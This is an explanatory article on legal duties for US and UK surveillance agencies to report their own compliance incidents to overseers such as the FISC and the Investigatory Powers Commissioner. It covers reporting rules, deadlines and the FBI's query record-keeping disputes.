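# Mandatory reporting of compliance incidents to surveillance overseers

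## Why overseers of secret surveillance depend on agencies' own reports

Mandatory reporting of compliance incidents is a legal duty on agencies that run secret surveillance to tell an independent overseer when they break the rules that govern it. A compliance incident occurs when an agency uses a surveillance power in a way that breaks the law, a court order or approved procedures. Examples include an analyst looking up an ex-partner in a database of intercepted email, or an engineer's software keeping messages past their deletion date, even if nobody reads them. In the United States the overseer is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves and supervises foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. In the United Kingdom it is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office, IPCO, oversees covert powers.

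Official misconduct usually comes to light when the people affected complain. When police search a house, the owner knows about it, can ask to see the warrant and can later ask a judge to throw out what the police found. Secret surveillance works only while its target is unaware of it, so the target can't complain, and the agency that broke the rules is often the only body able to know that it did. Agencies are therefore required to report their own violations.

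### How secrecy disables the ordinary checks

A person under foreign intelligence surveillance in the United States normally finds out only if the government wants to use the results in court, when it must give notice, as the Federal Judicial Center explains. That happens rarely. The government gave notice in six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain information of this kind, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The largest of the surveillance programs had an estimated 349,823 targets that year. Those targets are foreigners abroad, few of whom an American court will ever try, so criminal trials expose very little of what the agencies do.

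Even defendants may learn late that they were under surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the case of a permanent US resident who was arrested in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 180 months in prison. The government revealed only while he was serving that sentence that some of its evidence derived from earlier surveillance without a warrant. In February 2025, more than thirteen years after the 2011 searches, a federal district court held that agents had needed a warrant to search the intercepted material for his communications. It let the evidence stand because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith, and by March 2026 the case was on appeal for the second time. The FISC had reached the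 opposite view on warrants in 2024, so the legal question remains open. If prosecutors had never charged him, he would probably not have learned of the searches at all.

In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2015), the judge attributed another defendant's late notice of surveillance to the "Snowden fallout", the aftermath of intelligence contractor Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. People who only suspect surveillance have found it hard to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights workers could not challenge a surveillance program. Because the program was secret, they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to.

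Both countries use prior approval by a judge as a substitute, but a judge who hears only one side depends on that side for the facts. Proceedings before the FISC are usually *ex parte*, meaning that the government appears and the target does not. The FISC's *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019) stresses the statute's statement that the judge decides "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant." The court had approved surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *Fact-Checking FISA Applications* (Groden, 2021) recounts that the government later announced that two of the applications rested on false statements and omissions. The FISC first learned of most of these problems on 9 December 2019, when the Justice Department's inspector general published a report on them. By then the last of the surveillance orders was more than two years old.

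The judges do refuse some government requests. ODNI's figures for 2025 include a refusal of proposed surveillance rules for drug trafficking, which the court approved two months later after the government had tightened them. In January 2025 the court also rejected an application to use a classified technique, for lack of probable cause. It can appoint an *amicus curiae*, an outside expert who may argue for privacy. These are real checks on the government's legal reasoning, but they do much less to test whether the government has fully described its own conduct, because both the judge and the amicus work largely from the government's account.

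In 2013 the FISC's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the *Washington Post* that the court lacked the capacity to investigate noncompliance and had to rely on the accuracy of what the government gave it. He added that any other court enforcing its orders was in the same position. The comparison is accurate but incomplete, because in an ordinary case the party an order protects can tell the court that the other side has broken it. The FISC has no such party before it. Mandatory self-reporting is an attempt to give that role to the agency itself, which has the best information about a breach but also the most to lose by disclosing it.

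### The American system

Congress created the FISC in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). A Senate inquiry had found that the executive branch had long spied on people within the United States, without warrants, for their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Chief Justice designates the court's eleven judges, who are all federal district judges. Under the original scheme, the government needs a separate order for each target and must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

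Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, works differently. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without an individual warrant for each target. An American who writes to one of those foreigners is caught in the same net, which the agencies call incidental collection. The court approves the program as a whole, a year at a time. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification, a package that states what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies want and the procedures they will follow. The package contains three sets of procedures, and most compliance incidents are breaches of one or another of them:

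- Targeting procedures govern whom an agency may select. Before it "tasks" a selector, such as an email address or a phone number, it must assess that the user is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to yield foreign intelligence, and must write down why.
- Minimization procedures govern how agencies keep, use and share what they collect, with particular limits on information about Americans.
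- Querying procedures govern searches of raw information, meaning collected communications to which an agency has not yet applied minimization. A search term must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, with narrow exceptions for the FBI in criminal matters.

Only the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collect information under Section 702. Four agencies can search the raw information: these two, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center. A search is called a US-person query if its term identifies a US citizen, permanent resident or US organization. Most of the public argument is about these queries. The FBI ran 7,413 of them in 2025.

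The court reviews procedures and leaves individual choices to the agencies because there are too many targets for its judges to examine. With 349,823 targets and eleven judges, each judge would have had to examine about 32,000 targets in 2025, on top of the ordinary caseload of a district court. Instead, the judges review the written rules before the year begins and then rely on reports of how the agencies apply them. A certification can look lawful on paper even when the agencies' practice has departed from it, and the judges would learn of this only from the reports.

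If an FBI analyst searches the raw information for an American's name without a valid reason, the analyst may admit it or the bureau's own compliance staff may notice it. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) may also find it when they review the bureau's searches. NSD establishes what happened and reports it to the FISC, either in a separate notice or in a periodic report. A judge can then demand an explanation, hold a hearing or order a remedy, such as deleting information or recalling an intelligence report that contains it. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the court can narrow the government's authority or end it. Congress receives its own reports twice a year.

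ODNI says this duty requires every identified incident to be reported to the court, whether or not it affected an American. It does not cover incidents that nobody identified, such as a search that nobody logged or a breach that the agency's lawyers did not recognize as one.

NSD is the closest thing the system has to an outside inspector. Its lawyers do not work for the FBI or the NSA, and they look at agency records directly. For Section 702, they also form a joint team with ODNI that checks the agencies' conduct and measures their error rates (*28th Joint Assessment*, 2025). But NSD belongs to the executive branch and presents the government's surveillance applications to the FISC, so the judges hear about violations from the same office that asks them for permission. ODNI sends the joint assessments to the court, Congress and a federal privacy board every six months, but outsiders can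 do little to make up for NSD's lack of independence because the public versions come out years late. The 28th appeared in January 2025, and the 29th, published after it, covers June to November 2022.

### Section 702 after its lapse in June 2026

Section 702, the statute behind this surveillance, is no longer in force, although the surveillance continues. Congress has always given the law an expiry date. In 2024 it set that date at 20 April 2026, and it later moved the date to 12 June. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives voted down an extension on 11 June. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since its passage.

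Collection continued because of a transition rule that keeps any order issued under Section 702 in effect until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISC had issued such an order on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, and the FISC can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In its March ruling, the court also criticized the filtering tools agencies use on raw information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*.

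Supervision continues on the same terms because the repealed provisions still apply to orders that remain in effect and the court keeps its oversight authority. An improper search in December 2026 must be reported just as one in May must be. But the court has the most leverage during the yearly application, when the government needs a signature and the judges have a record of incidents in front of them. Unless Congress acts, there will be no application for the court to refuse in March 2027. The government would then generally need a separate order for each target, under the 1978 scheme.

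Congress had not restored the law by early December. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to attach an extension to the annual defense bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to settle the matter before the new Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed any renewal without major reforms, including a warrant requirement for searches aimed at Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that the question was still unsettled as of 18 November.

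### The British system

Britain's overseer faces the same difficulty, though it has more staff. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 combined in one statute most of the state's powers to intercept communications, hack devices and obtain data in bulk. For the most intrusive powers, the Act requires what officials call a double lock, in which a minister decides to issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, approval can follow within days. The Judicial Commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, apply the principles of judicial review to decide whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably have concluded that the warrant was necessary and proportionate. Like the judges of the FISC, they base their decisions on papers prepared by the applicant's side.

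Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner runs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which opened in 2017 and oversees more than 600 public authorities, including intelligence agencies, police forces and local councils. IPCO differs from the American arrangement mainly in employing inspectors, who visit agencies, choose warrants and records to examine, and question the staff who used them. Officials must give the Commissioner any documents and information the office requires for its work. Inspectors can therefore find a breach that an agency did not report, which a judge on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is unlikely to do when relying on the government's filings.

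Inspection also has limits, because inspectors see only a sample of an agency's systems, on certain days, and depend on the agency's own engineers, who built those systems, to explain them. The Act therefore also requires a public authority to tell the Commissioner of any relevant error it is aware of. A relevant error is a failure, of a kind described in a code of practice, to meet a requirement that the Commissioner reviews. This duty is limited too, since it does not cover errors the authority has not noticed. Usually the official who spots the mistake tells the authority's compliance staff, who report it to IPCO, and an inspector may then investigate. An error is classed as serious if the Commissioner considers that it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned. The Commissioner must then decide whether telling that person is in the public interest.

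Anyone who believes that an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to a separate body, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, without paying a fee or providing proof. The tribunal can demand the agency's secret records and examine them in private. This partly solves the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, but someone must still suspect surveillance and complain. Complainants who lose are usually told only that the tribunal made no determination in their favor, which could mean that the agency spied on them lawfully or not at all. Criminal trials help even less than in the United States, because British law generally bars the use of intercepted communications as evidence.

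### Compute records

Compute records are information that a government holds, or could demand, about AI chips, data centers, cloud customers and large training runs. They could show, for instance, how many chips each company rented, where the chips are and how long a training run lasted.

An official could misuse records obtained from a cloud provider much as an analyst could misuse intercepted email, by looking up a company to help its competitor or put pressure on its owners. The provider knows when it receives a demand for records, but its customers may not, especially if the law forbids the provider to tell anyone. Once the records are in a government database, neither the provider nor its customers can see who searches them or why, so an overseer would again depend largely on the agency to report its own misuse.

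## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how soon

An agency usually learns of a violation in stages. For example, an engineer notices that some messages were kept past their deletion date, a lawyer works out which rule applied to them, and weeks later a compliance office concludes that the agency broke it. Whoever writes a reporting rule has to decide which of these moments starts the reporting period, and that choice can matter more than the number of days allowed.

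### Rule 13

Rule 13 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) sets out the American duty to report. The rules took effect on 1 November 2010, replacing the 2006 rules. The court can amend them only through the federal procedure for court rules, which normally includes public notice and comment, so the public should be able to see any change to Rule 13.

Rule 13(a) applies when the government discovers that one of its submissions to the court contained "a misstatement or omission of material fact". In 2011, for example, it filed a letter correcting its account of how the NSA collected internet traffic. Rule 13(b) applies when the government discovers that it has used an authority in a way that did not comply with the court's approval or with applicable law. A single mistake can fall under both rules, for instance if an agency describes a search tool wrongly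 to the court and then uses it in a way the court never approved.

In either case the government must "immediately" inform, in writing, the judge who received the original submission. The notice has to set out:

- the misstatement, omission or non-compliance and, under Rule 13(a), any necessary correction
- the relevant facts and circumstances
- any change the government has made, or proposes to make, in how it uses the authority
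- how it proposes to dispose of or treat any information it obtained as a result

An error in a submission must be reported only if it is material, and the government is the first to judge whether it is. Rule 13(b) has no materiality threshold, so the government must report any breach, however small.

The list does not mention dates. "Facts and circumstances" may well cover them, but nothing expressly requires the government to state when a violation began or when somebody first noticed it. Without the second date, a judge can't tell whether a notice was immediate, though the rules allow the judge to order a party to supply any information the judge considers necessary. Rule 13 also sets no outer limit for "immediately", so the separate rule on counting periods of time in calendar days has no period to apply to.

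Rule 13 requires a report only after a problem has come to light, but Rule 16 requires the government to file a return after carrying out any search under a court order. The return is due within 90 days, or with the government's renewal application if that comes sooner. It must certify that the government followed the order or explain how it departed from it, so somebody has to check before signing. Section 702 surveillance has no individual orders on which to file returns, and the court relies there on Rule 13 and on reporting requirements in its own rulings.

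### When the government "discovers" a violation

Officials can know every fact about an incident without having decided that it broke a rule. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved that year's Section 702 certifications in March, describes an example at the FBI. A filter in one of the bureau's systems let staff choose from a list of people in contact with a surveillance target and read those people's messages. Each choice had to meet the legal standard for queries if it counted as a new query, but not if it only sorted the results of an earlier one. The government was still considering the question in September 2024, when the court ordered it to report back. NSD concluded in February 2025 that these were queries, and the FBI switched the filter off. On a generous reading of Rule 13, the government did not discover a violation until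 February 2025, although FBI staff had been using the filter before September 2024.

The word "government" adds to the uncertainty because Rule 13 puts the duty on the government as a whole, but in practice NSD writes the notices. If an NSA analyst recognizes a breach on a Monday and NSD hears about it two weeks later, the clock would start on that Monday under a strict reading, or much later if it starts only when NSD reaches a legal conclusion. The text does not settle which reading is right.

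Months can pass before an audit reveals a problem. Since April 2024 the law has required the Justice Department to audit each FBI US-person query within 180 days. An improper query in January might not be found until July, and a notice filed that week would still count as immediate. By mid-March 2025 the court had received notices covering 4,732 queries audited under this requirement, of which 31 had failed the legal standard.

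The government files notices in stages to keep the judges informed while it investigates, although Rule 13 does not mention stages. A preliminary notice reports a possible incident before all the facts are known, supplemental notices add what investigators learn, and a final notice closes the inquiry.

One series of notices concerned an automatic alert in an FBI system that marked certain items as empty. The deletion software could treat any marked item as one that a person had reviewed, and keep it longer than the rules allowed. In a supplemental notice on 1 October 2024, the government reported that the alert might have marked emails that had no text in the body but did have information in their headers. The FBI turned the alert off by 22 October. By the final notice on 23 December, the investigation had ended, but the FBI still did not know how much it had kept too long because it couldn't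 tell the automatic markings from the others. The court accepted this because the items probably held little data.

Early notice also gives a judge the chance to disagree about whether a violation occurred. One NSA system searched Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had targeted under Executive Order 12333, which governs surveillance outside FISA. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so some of the searches might have fallen outside the Section 702 standard. In December 2024 the government filed what it called a final notice, arguing that internal policies had kept the NSA's use of the order within FISA's narrower definition, so the difference between the definitions had caused no violations. The judge found that the information provided did not fully support this conclusion and required a further explanation by 1 May 2025. If the government had reported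 only violations it had confirmed, the judge would have had no chance to test this argument.

Quarterly reports on Section 702 put the individual notices in context. The one for December 2024 ran to more than 100 pages. Under the March 2025 order, each report must describe every instance in which FBI staff searched raw information solely for evidence of a crime, and state whether the search complied with the rules. It must also give:

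- the number of US-person queries the FBI ran
- how often any agency wrongly recorded whether a search term belonged to an American
- how many times FBI staff ran a batch job, which makes many searches at once, with and without a bureau lawyer's approval

Much of this activity is lawful, but the court needs the totals to judge how common violations are. Ten improper searches reported in a notice would be 20% of the total if the FBI ran 50 searches, but only 0.2% if it ran 5,000.

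The court sets its own reporting dates for long investigations. It ordered the government to report by 1 May 2025 on data the FBI had kept too long, and every 90 days after that if the matter was still open. Such orders give the judges a firmer timetable than Rule 13 does, but they can lapse. The March 2025 opinion released the government from any reporting requirement in earlier Section 702 approval rulings that the opinion did not repeat.

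### The NSA's five business days

Reporting within the executive branch has a firmer deadline. Under its targeting procedures, when the NSA learns that a Section 702 target is in the United States, or that a target it took for a foreigner is a US person, it must stop collecting from that person's accounts without delay. Within five business days, it must also report to NSD and to ODNI's offices of the general counsel and the civil liberties protection officer. NSD then determines whether anyone broke a rule. There may be no violation, since a foreign target may have just travelled to the United States.

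The five days begin as soon as the NSA learns where the target is or who the target is, even if it has not decided that it did something wrong. Lateness can therefore be measured, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received figures for it after the NSA began moving its compliance reporting to a new system on 27 August 2024. From June to August there were 63 late notifications, involving about 22 targets. From September to November there were 889, involving about 231 targets, with an average delay of about 11 business days. In 828 of the 889 cases, someone had been using the account in the United States, or the NSA could not resolve conflicting information about where the target was. In the other 61, the target turned out to be a US person.

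Suppose the NSA learned on Monday 9 September 2024 that a target was in Chicago. Its report was due by Monday 16 September. An average late report would have arrived on Tuesday 24 September if the 11 business days run from the discovery, or on Tuesday 1 October if they run from the deadline. NSD could not begin to check whether the NSA had broken a rule until the report arrived, so any notice to the court would have been delayed too.

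The government told the court that the new system had not prevented staff from making reports, and had not led to more mistaken targeting or slower removal of targets. If that is right, the people concerned probably suffered little extra intrusion, because the NSA had already stopped collecting from them. Still, the number of late notifications rose fourteenfold. The figures leave out notifications that arrived on time, so they don't show what share was late. The government sent the court a preliminary notice twelve weeks after the changeover began, and was still investigating the causes in December. The court ordered an update by 1 June 2025 and every 90 days after that until the government had fixed the problem.

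### Relevant errors in the United Kingdom

British law imposes the reporting duty on more parties than Rule 13 does, but it covers a narrower range of incidents. Section 235 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires telecommunications and postal companies, as well as public authorities, to report the relevant errors they are aware of, whereas Rule 13 places no duty on companies. A phone company that receives a demand for the wrong customer's records may notice the mistake before the police do, which gives the Commissioner a second possible source of reports.

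The definition in section 231(9) of the Act's *Part 8 Oversight arrangements* covers only failures of a kind that a code of practice describes, so much of what the overseer hears about depends on these codes, which the Home Office publishes. The Commissioner must keep the definition under review, but the duty does not cover a breach that no code describes. Rule 13(b) has no comparable gap because it covers any departure from the court's approval or the law.

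For phone taps and other interception, the current *Interception of communications code of practice*, from June 2025, identifies four kinds of relevant error:

- intercepting communications without lawful authority
- obtaining secondary data, meaning information about a message rather than its content, in a way the warrant does not allow
- ignoring the extra safeguards for groups such as members of Parliament, lawyers and journalists
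- breaking the limits on using, sharing or keeping the material

The code's examples include a mistyped phone number, a tap that continues after the warrant is cancelled, and a software fault. An error can occur only once interception has begun, so a wrong number corrected before then is not reportable. If a foreign agency supplied the wrong number and the British agency relied on it in good faith, the mistake is not a relevant error, but the British agency should still tell the Commissioner on the same timetable.

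Under that timetable, the authority must report a relevant error as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than ten working days after "appropriate internal governance processes" have established that it occurred. This limit is less strict than it sounds because the ten days start only once the authority has confirmed the error. Suppose an analyst suspected a mistake on Monday 1 June 2026 and the agency's compliance staff confirmed it on Friday 26 June. A report on Friday 10 July, 39 days after the first suspicion, would meet the limit. If the facts are still incomplete by the deadline, the authority must send an initial notification, explaining what it is doing to establish them and estimating when it will send the full report.

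To guard against slow confirmation, the authority must try to confirm a suspected error as quickly as is reasonably practicable, and the Commissioner can review the internal process it uses. When it reports, the authority must also state when it first identified a possible error, a date that Rule 13 does not expressly require. The full report must cover the cause, the amount of material involved, any unintended intrusion on other people, what the authority did about the error, whether it kept or destroyed the material, and how it will prevent a repeat.

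A different rule applies to mistakes by companies, because only a public authority can make a relevant error. An authority that discovers or suspects a company's mistake should tell the Commissioner "straight away". The code therefore allows authorities more time to report their own confirmed mistakes than a company's suspected ones.

### Recordable and reportable errors

The rules differ again for communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Under an earlier edition of the *Communications data code of practice*, an error was reportable if it led someone to acquire or disclose data wrongly, and recordable if someone caught it first. If an official copied a phone number wrongly and the authority received a stranger's call records, it had to notify the Commissioner within five working days of establishing the error. If a colleague noticed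 the mistake before any data arrived, the authority only had to record and explain it, and keep the record for inspectors. Requesting data that the authority already held was also recordable.

The case for the distinction is that wrongly acquired data can do serious damage. According to the earlier code, such errors could, in extreme cases, lead to an innocent person being detained or accused. The drawback is that near misses show where a procedure is weak, but the Commissioner learned of them only if inspectors looked at the authority's own list.

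The section on errors in the current *Communications data code of practice*, from June 2025, no longer uses either term but keeps the distinction. An error is relevant only if an authority failed to meet a requirement and someone also wrongly acquired or disclosed data. For errors in general, a senior official must carry out regular reviews and keep a written record of each one. The reporting deadline is oddly worded as "no later than five to ten working days" after internal processes have established the error, which in practice seems to allow ten. Unlike the interception code, this one does not call for the authority to state when it first suspected a problem.

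The point from which the reporting deadline runs has moved later. *Accredited SPoC Notifying IOCCO of a Reportable Error*, a form from the previous regime, gave officials five working days from discovering an error to report it. (IOCCO was one of IPCO's predecessors, and a SPoC is the trained official who obtains the data.) The next version counted five days from establishing the error, and the current one allows up to ten from the end of an internal process. Extra time can make reports more accurate and save inspectors from spending effort on false alarms. But even under the shorter limit, authorities sometimes first reported errors months or even years after they occurred, as IPCO noted in its report for 2017. They could do so without missing a deadline, because none of these limits runs from the error itself.

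### What the 2024 Act changed

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 widened the definition of a relevant error. Previously, an error counted only if it was of a kind identified in a code issued under the 2016 Act. Since 14 October 2024, codes under three older statutes also count, and these cover powers such as the use of informants, undercover officers and secret entry to property. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) recorded a rise in errors reported by the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency. The wider definition applied for only the last eleven weeks of 2024, so it probably explains little of the increase. The Commissioner judged none of the year's errors serious.

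The 2024 Act also dealt with leaks and losses of personal data at telecommunications companies. A company must normally report such a breach to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. But if the breach involved an interception warrant, reporting it could reveal the warrant, which the company has a legal duty to keep secret. Under section 235A, a new part of the Act's *Part 8 Oversight arrangements*, the company instead tells the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and a Judicial Commissioner must pass information about the breach to the Information Commissioner. If the Information Commissioner considers the breach serious, meaning likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the case returns to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who decides whether telling the person affected is in the public interest.

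The interception code requires the company to report without undue delay, but also advises it to consult the agency that obtained the warrant before reporting, so that their reports are consistent. The agency may therefore learn of the breach before the overseer does.

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Reporter | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC Rule 13(a) | Government discovers a material misstatement or omission in a submission | Immediately | US government, in practice NSD | Judge who received the submission | The error and its correction; facts; changes in how the government uses the authority; plan for the information obtained |
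| FISC Rule 13(b) | Government discovers a breach of the court's approval or the law | Immediately | US government, in practice NSD | Judge who received the submission | The breach; facts; changes in how the government uses the authority; plan for the information obtained |
| NSA targeting procedures | NSA learns that a target is in the United States or is a US person | Five business days | NSA | NSD and two ODNI offices | The incident; NSD then makes its own inquiries |
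| UK interception code | Internal process confirms a relevant error | As soon as reasonably practicable; ten working days at most | Public authority, or a company that is aware of the error | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Date first suspected; cause; amount of material; unintended intrusion; action taken; whether the authority kept the material; prevention |
| UK communications data code | Internal process confirms an error that led to wrong acquisition or disclosure | As soon as practicable; "five to ten working days" at most | Public authority that made the error | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Cause; unintended intrusion; action taken; prevention |
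| UK section 235A | Personal data breach that secrecy rules stop a company from reporting in the usual way | Without undue delay | Telecommunications company | Investigatory Powers Commissioner; a Judicial Commissioner then informs the Information Commissioner | Factual description, including the quantity of data |

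## Recording searches so that improper ones can be found

These deadlines start only when somebody notices a violation. An improper database search leaves no trace outside the agency, so reviewers must rely almost entirely on what the computer system recorded. The best-documented example is the FBI's searches of raw information between 2017 and 2023. For years the bureau logged its staff's search terms but did not mark which ones belonged to Americans or require staff to write down a reason for the search. Reviewers still found serious violations, and more emerged after the courts made the bureau keep better records.

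### What a reviewer has to check

DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, sets out the three conditions that an FBI search must meet to count as reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence:

- Authorized purpose: the person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence.
- Justification: that person must have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some.
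- Reasonable design: the search term must be tailored to retrieve foreign intelligence without unnecessarily retrieving other information.

An agent who looks up a former partner has no proper purpose. An agent who looks up everyone who attended a conference, in case one of them is a spy, has a proper purpose but no facts to justify searching for most of them. If the agent has good reason to suspect an attendee named John Smith but searches only for "Smith", the search is badly designed.

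A log of search terms is enough to catch the last of these mistakes, since "Smith" is obviously too broad. It helps little with the other two, because a search for the same email address can be proper or improper depending on who typed it and what that person knew, so the reviewer also needs to know the reason for the search.

NSD's lawyers traditionally checked FBI searches by sampling. They took a selection of logged queries and tested each against the standard. If the log gave no reason, they had to ask the person who had run the search, often months later. An analyst who had run hundreds of searches since then might not remember, or might come up with a justification that hadn't occurred to anyone at the time. (The 2024 requirement to audit every US-person query does not extend to other searches.)

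For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, these audits found no significant problems with FBI searches. NSD began to see more violations in about 2016. FBI staff may have become more careless, or reviewers may have got better at spotting mistakes. The early audits can't show which explanation is right, because the reviewers had the same sparse records.

Many of the violations came from batch jobs, in which a single justification covered a whole list of terms, so one bad decision about a list of 10,000 names could produce 10,000 violations. Staff ran these jobs with a tool in DIVS, a system for searching many FBI databases at once. NSD found that some users had a general reason for searching the whole list, such as checking a group of people for damaging information, but had not considered whether each name met the standard.

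### The October 2018 opinion

In January 2018 Congress required the government to write separate querying procedures for Section 702, including a way to record each US-person query term, and to submit them to the FISC each year. The court received the FBI's first set that spring, along with reports of what FBI staff had been doing under the old rules. It appointed outside advisers, held hearings and ruled on 18 October 2018. It approved most of the government's package but not the FBI's rules on searches, as ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* recounts.

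The opinion gave the public its first sense of how often the FBI searched. In 2017 FBI staff ran about 3.1 million queries of raw FISA information on one system, or roughly 8,500 a day. That year, the other three agencies with access to raw Section 702 information together used about 7,500 US-person terms to search its contents. The FBI's figure covers every query on the system, whether or not it concerned an American, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

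Nobody could say how many of the queries concerned Americans, because the FBI never recorded it. The court thought it likely that "a significant percentage" did, given the bureau's domestic focus. Just Security's *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II* went further, concluding that the FBI almost certainly ran several million US-person queries a year. That is possible, since the FBI had other systems too, but it depends on the unrecorded proportion. For this system alone, the total would have been 310,000 if one query in ten concerned an American, and about 2.2 million if seven in ten did.

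The largest violation described in the opinion took place between 24 and 27 March 2017. FBI staff searched for more than 70,000 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, linked to people who had access to the bureau's buildings and computer systems. One person may have several identifiers, so the number of people was probably smaller. Staff ran the searches despite advice from the office of the FBI's general counsel not to do so without its approval and NSD's. Having access to an FBI building is no reason to think that a person's messages contain foreign intelligence, even though looking for a foreign spy inside the bureau is a legitimate purpose.

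The FBI also ran 6,800 queries using Social Security numbers on a single day in December 2017, The Daily Beast reported when the government released the opinion a year after the ruling. Another unit used about 57,000 identifiers to search communications metadata, meaning information about messages rather than their contents. The opinion also mentioned a few searches for personal reasons, including a contract linguist's searches for himself, his relatives and other FBI employees.

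Most of the known violations may have been large because large ones are easier to find. A batch of 70,000 terms stands out in any log, even if the log records no reason for it. A single search for a neighbor's phone number, on a day with 8,500 other searches, looks like ordinary work. Reviewers would find it only if it fell into their sample and they asked the right question about it.

The lack of US-person markings also made the sampling less efficient. Suppose a fifth of the searches in a log concern Americans, and a reviewer has time to examine 1,000 searches. If the log marks the searches about Americans, the reviewer can examine 1,000 of them. Without markings, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 200, and the reviewer will first have to identify them.

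The FISC found two faults. First, the FBI's procedures did not meet the new requirement to keep a record of each US-person query term, because the bureau recorded all its search terms together without distinguishing those about US persons. Second, the many unjustified searches meant that the procedures, as the FBI applied them, did not adequately protect Americans' information and were inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court connected the second fault with the FBI's lack of a requirement for written reasons. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center all required their staff to explain in writing why a US-person query was likely to return foreign intelligence.

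The court also noticed that the FBI and NSD did not agree on what the standard meant. Better records alone could not fix this, because an agent who sincerely believes it is lawful to check a list of job applicants against intercepted email will record that as the reason for the search. But a reviewer who reads the record will at least discover the disagreement and can take it to the court.

### The dispute over what "a record" means

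The government filed an amended submission on 18 September 2018, after the court had raised its concerns but before it ruled. According to a summary by Lawfare, a website on national security law, the amendment narrowed some exemptions for training and oversight but left the FBI's record-keeping as it was. The government explained that changing the record-keeping would hamper operations, because FBI staff often have only a phone number or an email address and don't know whose it is. Having to establish the owner's nationality before each search would take time, and staff might have to dig further into the private life of somebody who turned out to be irrelevant.

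The court was not persuaded, and the government appealed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR), a panel of three judges that hears appeals from the FISC. The case was largely about the statute's requirement that agencies have a technical means of recording "each United States person query term" they use. The U.S. government's *FISCR U.S. Reply Brief* (2019), filed on 29 January, argued that the FBI already met this requirement because it recorded every term its staff searched for, which necessarily included every US-person term. On the government's reading, the statute did not require the FBI to note which ones those were.

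The advisers' *FISCR Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) maintained that the FISC had read the provision properly and that the FBI's procedures were inconsistent with it. The government's reading makes the words "United States person" redundant, since Congress could have required a record of all search terms if it had wanted one. A library required to keep a record of each overdue book would not comply by producing its full catalog, even though the catalog includes every overdue book.

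At the hearing, Judge David Sentelle asked whether the statute also required a record of every query that involved a US person, according to the transcript from the FISCR (2019). The government's lawyer replied that the government did not read it that way, and that the duty was to record the term itself. Sentelle then had the lawyer read the provision aloud and focused on the words "each United States person query term".

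The government had a better argument, based on the law's history. In 2015 Congress had required the intelligence agencies to publish how many US-person terms they used, but had exempted the FBI. The government argued that it would be odd for Congress to excuse the FBI from counting these searches and then require it to identify each one. But Congress may well have exempted the FBI in 2015 because the FBI kept no such records, and Congress was free to change that policy later. The 2018 provision did not exempt the FBI.

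On 12 July 2019 the Court of Review upheld the FISC on this point. It held that the FBI's records had to show which query terms belonged to US persons, and that a general log of searches was not enough. It did not decide whether the lack of written reasons also violated the statute or the Fourth Amendment, because the failure to identify US-person terms was enough to reject the procedures.

The government nevertheless changed both practices. The FISC approved the new procedures on 4 September 2019, and Georgetown Law's *Document Links*, a collection of FISC rulings, gives their wording. The FBI had to keep an electronic record of each US-person query term. Before reading the contents of any messages retrieved by such a search, staff also had to "provide a written statement of facts" showing why the search had been likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

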